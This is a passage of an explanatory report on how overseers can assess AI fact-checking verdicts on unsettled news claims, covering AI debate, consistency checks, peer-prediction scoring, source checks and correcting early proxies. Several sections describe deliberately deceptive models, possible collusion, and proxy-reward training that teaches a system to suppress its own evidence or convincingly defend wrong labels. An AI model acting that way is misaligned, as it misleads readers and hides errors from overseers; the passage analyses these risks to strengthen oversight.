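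Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about Covid-19. The 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half sceptical. They gave a verdict, questioned the AI systems over three rounds and then gave a verdict again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies, where they heard from a single AI adviser. When that adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, half of those judges changed their minds.

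The judges also stated their confidence. Their final answers had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They were overconfident in both cases, but less so after debate.

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Each participant read one debate on an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after. That is a real improvement, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. Consultancy didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

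AI judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because their training data contained the facts. Debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Google's small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their answers, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Mixing models reversed this pattern, most clearly in panels of seven.

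Developers could also use a judge's decisions as rewards in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three of five pairs of models, the judge's macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic as well as the proposer, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs gained nothing.

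Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tested the criticism instead of just summarising it. In one of the critic-judge pairs where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic's opening message produced almost all of the benefit, so a single independent critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues measured only how accurate the rewards were and did not train a model on them.

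*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to news checking. Two models debated claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset built from fact-checking articles, and a third gave the verdict. After training, this system beat earlier methods by 3.0% when it had the annotators' evidence and by 1.8% when it had to use search results. These gains amount to at most 15 and 9 of the 500 test claims, and AVeriTeC's annotators often disagreed about the labels.

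### From settled to unsettled claims

All four teams used questions with known answers, and Rahman and colleagues also excluded claims whose truth depended heavily on when someone asked. Their results apply only partly to the depot claim.

In the experiments with people, one debater always defended a true statement, usually with published evidence. On the morning of the fire, neither side would have had any evidence about the cause. A judge who had to choose between "true" and "false" could only have rewarded the more persuasive debater. The platform could instead have held a debate on whether the evidence public that day established the cause. That question had an answer on 4 March, so the experimental results apply to it more directly.

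Debate can also reveal evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, and less when the judge could read it too. For breaking news, a debater might find an eyewitness account that the reader had missed, but it could not find the investigator's report, which comes out eight months later.

Judges can test a program on a difficult input, but they can't rerun a fire to check a claim about it. On 5 March, the debater arguing "false" would have cited the fire service, and a sensible judge would have agreed. An evaluator can measure how often judges side with the wrong debater by recording debates about unresolved claims and scoring the judges' decisions once the claims settle.

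### Consistency checks

Suppose a system gives the depot claim a 70% chance of being true. Asked separately, it gives a 45% chance to "Something other than an electric bus battery started the fire." Exactly one of these statements is true, but the probabilities add up to 115%. A gambler could sell the system two bets, each paying $1 if its statement is true, at prices that match the system's probabilities, 70 cents and 45 cents. The gambler would collect $1.15 and pay out only $1 whatever the investigator found. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes this exposure to a guaranteed loss as the classical argument for requiring coherent probabilities.

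Paleka and Sudhir turn the idea into a measure. If *p* is the probability of a claim and *q* that of its negation:

violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The result is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.70 and 0.45, it is about 0.024. Paleka and Sudhir count a check as failed when the result reaches 0.01, which is roughly the result for probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks.

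An overseer can correct part of the error without knowing the outcome. Changing the two probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5% lowers the sum of their Brier scores by 0.011 whether the claim is true or false. Most of the penalty remains, however, because the scores still add up to 0.28 if the claim is true and 0.78 if it is false.

Consistency is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Paleka and Sudhir compared forecasting systems on several kinds of consistency check. The most informative one tested whether the probability of two events both happening equalled the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on the same questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the more consistent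 systems tended to be less accurate. Any positive correlation is partly due to stronger models doing better at both. A system can also pass the negation check by answering 50% to every question, just as a system that gives categories instead of probabilities can pass by always answering "unverified".

Forcing a system to be consistent may not make it more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took forecasts from GPT-5.1 and tried several ways of reconciling them:

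| Method | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | 2.8% better | All |
| A language model without special training | 4.0% worse | All |
| A model trained to compare the reasoning behind the forecasts | 9.3% better | 82–90% |

When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the evidence behind the forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training for accuracy on real outcomes also made forecasts more consistent, even though the training did not target consistency.

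The simplest checks may no longer separate good models from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to related outcomes of one event, and most models did very well. GPT-5.1's failures came from questions it answered separately, so an overseer should ask related questions in separate conversations.

A consistent system can still be wrong every time. On 5 March, a system that relied on the fire service could have given a 5% chance to a battery fire and 95% to any other cause. Those probabilities would have passed the negation check but misled every reader who asked.

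### Scoring answers against other answers

An overseer could also compare a verdict with other people's verdicts. Paying people just for agreeing works badly, because they then report what they expect others to say. Economists and computer scientists have designed subtler schemes. In the Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, since those with a real reason for an answer tend to expect more people to give it than others do. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn points for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters.

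Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs an outcome. Participants state a probability one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast the market may close at random, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final few participants get a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for moving the forecast closer to the last one. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the participant's own was *q* and the last was *r*, then:

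payment = *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Suppose the market on the depot claim stands at 40% on the morning of 5 March. A participant reads the spokesman's statement and lowers the forecast to 10%, and the market later closes at 5%. This participant receives 0.05 ln(0.10/0.40) + 0.95 ln(0.90/0.60), or about 0.32. A second participant realises that the witness arrived too late to see the fire start and moves the forecast from 10% back to 40%. If the others don't follow and the market still closes at 5%, the second participant loses 0.32. If payments had instead been based on the investigator's report, which confirmed the claim, the first participant would have lost 1.39 and the second would have gained 1.39.

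Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting can be each participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. They assume that participants start from the same beliefs and that each one's private information is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. The independence assumption fails here because everyone relied on the same spokesman. The market does discourage one kind of empty agreement, since repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

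In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply a related method to language models. A small model predicts one system's answer, first without help and then after reading another system's answer. The second system scores well if its answer improves the prediction. Using only these scores, Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately made deceptive, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The small model had only 0.135 billion parameters. When small models instead judged answers directly, they did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

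In the retraining experiment, however, the small model compared answers from four systems, only one of which had been instructed to deceive. The questions came from subjects such as mathematics and medicine, where a correct answer helps predict what other competent systems will say. On 5 March, four honest systems that had read the spokesman's statement would have predicted each other's mistakes just as well. Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens when models collude, and systems that share a source can produce the same result without colluding.

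### Checking the sources

On the day an answer appears, an overseer can also check whether its sources exist, say what the answer claims and are independent of each other. Most of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's sample gave readers no source to check.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system responds. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't qualify, because an explanation can be convincing and wrong. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing errors. Opening citations at random meets the standard if the claim being tested is that all the cited sources say what the answer claims.

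Suppose an answer cites ten sources, and two of them don't support the claims they're cited for. A checker who opens one at random has a 20% chance of finding a bad one, and a checker who opens five has a 78% chance. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the checker wrongly faults 5% of sound citations, an answer with only sound citations will fail at least one of five checks 23% of the time.

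Software can usually check whether a cited page exists, but somebody has to read the page to check whether it supports the answer. The AI system that returned "true" at 8:15 cited battery fires in other cities. Those fires were not evidence about the cause of the fire in Verrow, even if they all happened and the system described them correctly.

The independence of sources is the hardest property to check. On 5 March, an answer of "false" might have cited five news sites. All five pages would have existed and reported that the fire began at the diesel pumps, but they would all have quoted the same spokesman, who had relied on one witness. Someone who traced the reports back would have found one source instead of five, and might have asked when the witness arrived.

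Even a perfect source check shows only how well the evidence supports an answer, so source checks suit evidence-bound labels much better than final labels.

### Correcting an early proxy with late outcomes

Suppose a platform has a panel of judges mark 5,000 verdicts as they arrive, and the panel marks 88% of them right. The panel is a proxy for the final labels, and the platform doesn't know how good a proxy it is. It therefore picks 300 of the verdicts at random and follows the claims until they settle:

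| | Turned out right | Turned out wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel marked right | 243 | 24 | 267 |
| Panel marked wrong | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 249 | 51 | 300 |

In this sample, the panel marked 89% of the verdicts as correct, but only 83% were. Subtracting this 6-point overestimate from the panel's 88% gives a corrected estimate of 82% for all 5,000 verdicts.

The panel liked a slightly higher share of the verdicts in the random sample than in the full set. The correction adjusts the sample's own figure of 83% for this and reduces the margin of error from about 4.3 points either way to 3.5. The reduction is larger when the proxy and the final labels agree more often.

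The estimate depends on several assumptions. The platform must choose the 300 at random from all 5,000, not just from those that settled first, which may be easier. It must also track all 300 until they settle. If 30 never do, the best and worst possible estimates are 10 percentage points apart. The final labels must be correct, and the margin of error holds only if the verdicts concern separate events.

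The correction applies to the average, not to any single verdict. A panel that is 6 points too generous overall might be accurate on sport and 15 points too generous on accidents, so a platform that wants separate figures needs a larger sample of each kind of claim. The correction also arrives late, so the platform has to apply last year's 6 points to this month's verdicts, which works only if the claims, the panel and the AI system have not changed much. Training the system to please the panel would break that condition.

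### What a model learns from a proxy

Suppose that early on 5 March, before the fact-checking site has published anything, a system compares the witness's account with time-stamped photographs and estimates a 70% chance that a battery started the fire. Because fact-checkers usually trust the fire service, it also predicts with 90% confidence that the first fact-check will rate the claim false. If the developer rewards the system with a Brier score against the final label, its best answer is 70%. If the developer uses the first fact-check as the label, its best answer is 10%. The scoring rule is proper in both cases, but in the second it rewards an honest prediction of the fact-checkers' verdict. Over thousands of claims, this training would teach the system to suppress its own evidence whenever it expected the fact-checkers to disagree.

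Developers have reasons to accept an early consensus as the reward, since it arrives sooner than the outcome and may be less noisy. To study the noise, Levy took mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. Levy then replaced the correct answer with a random target, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did from the correct answers, but in another it learned little more than the required format. Levy therefore used Polymarket prices as the target for real events.

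Training on published labels can also teach a model to argue for them. He and colleagues had a language model stage debates on 3,068 AVeriTeC claims, and its verdicts differed from the dataset's labels on 920 of them (30%). For each of these, another model wrote a justification showing how the debate could have led to the published label, and the researchers trained their system to prefer it to the original reasoning. This corrected the system's mistakes when the label was right, but it also taught the system to defend any wrong labels convincingly, which would make those errors harder for an overseer to notice.

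A developer can limit the damage by keeping the audited sample out of training. If the proxy overrated the system's verdicts by 6 points before training and overrates them by 12 points afterwards, the system has learned to exploit the proxy's errors. Training on the 300 audited verdicts would hide this, because the system could do well on them without improving elsewhere.

The developer could also ask for two probabilities, one that the first fact-check will rate the claim true and one that the final label will be "true". On 5 March the system with the photographs would have given 10% and 70%. The developer could have scored the 10% that evening and the 70% in November. Meanwhile, the platform could have seen from the gap that the system was predicting a change in the consensus, and a person could have asked why.
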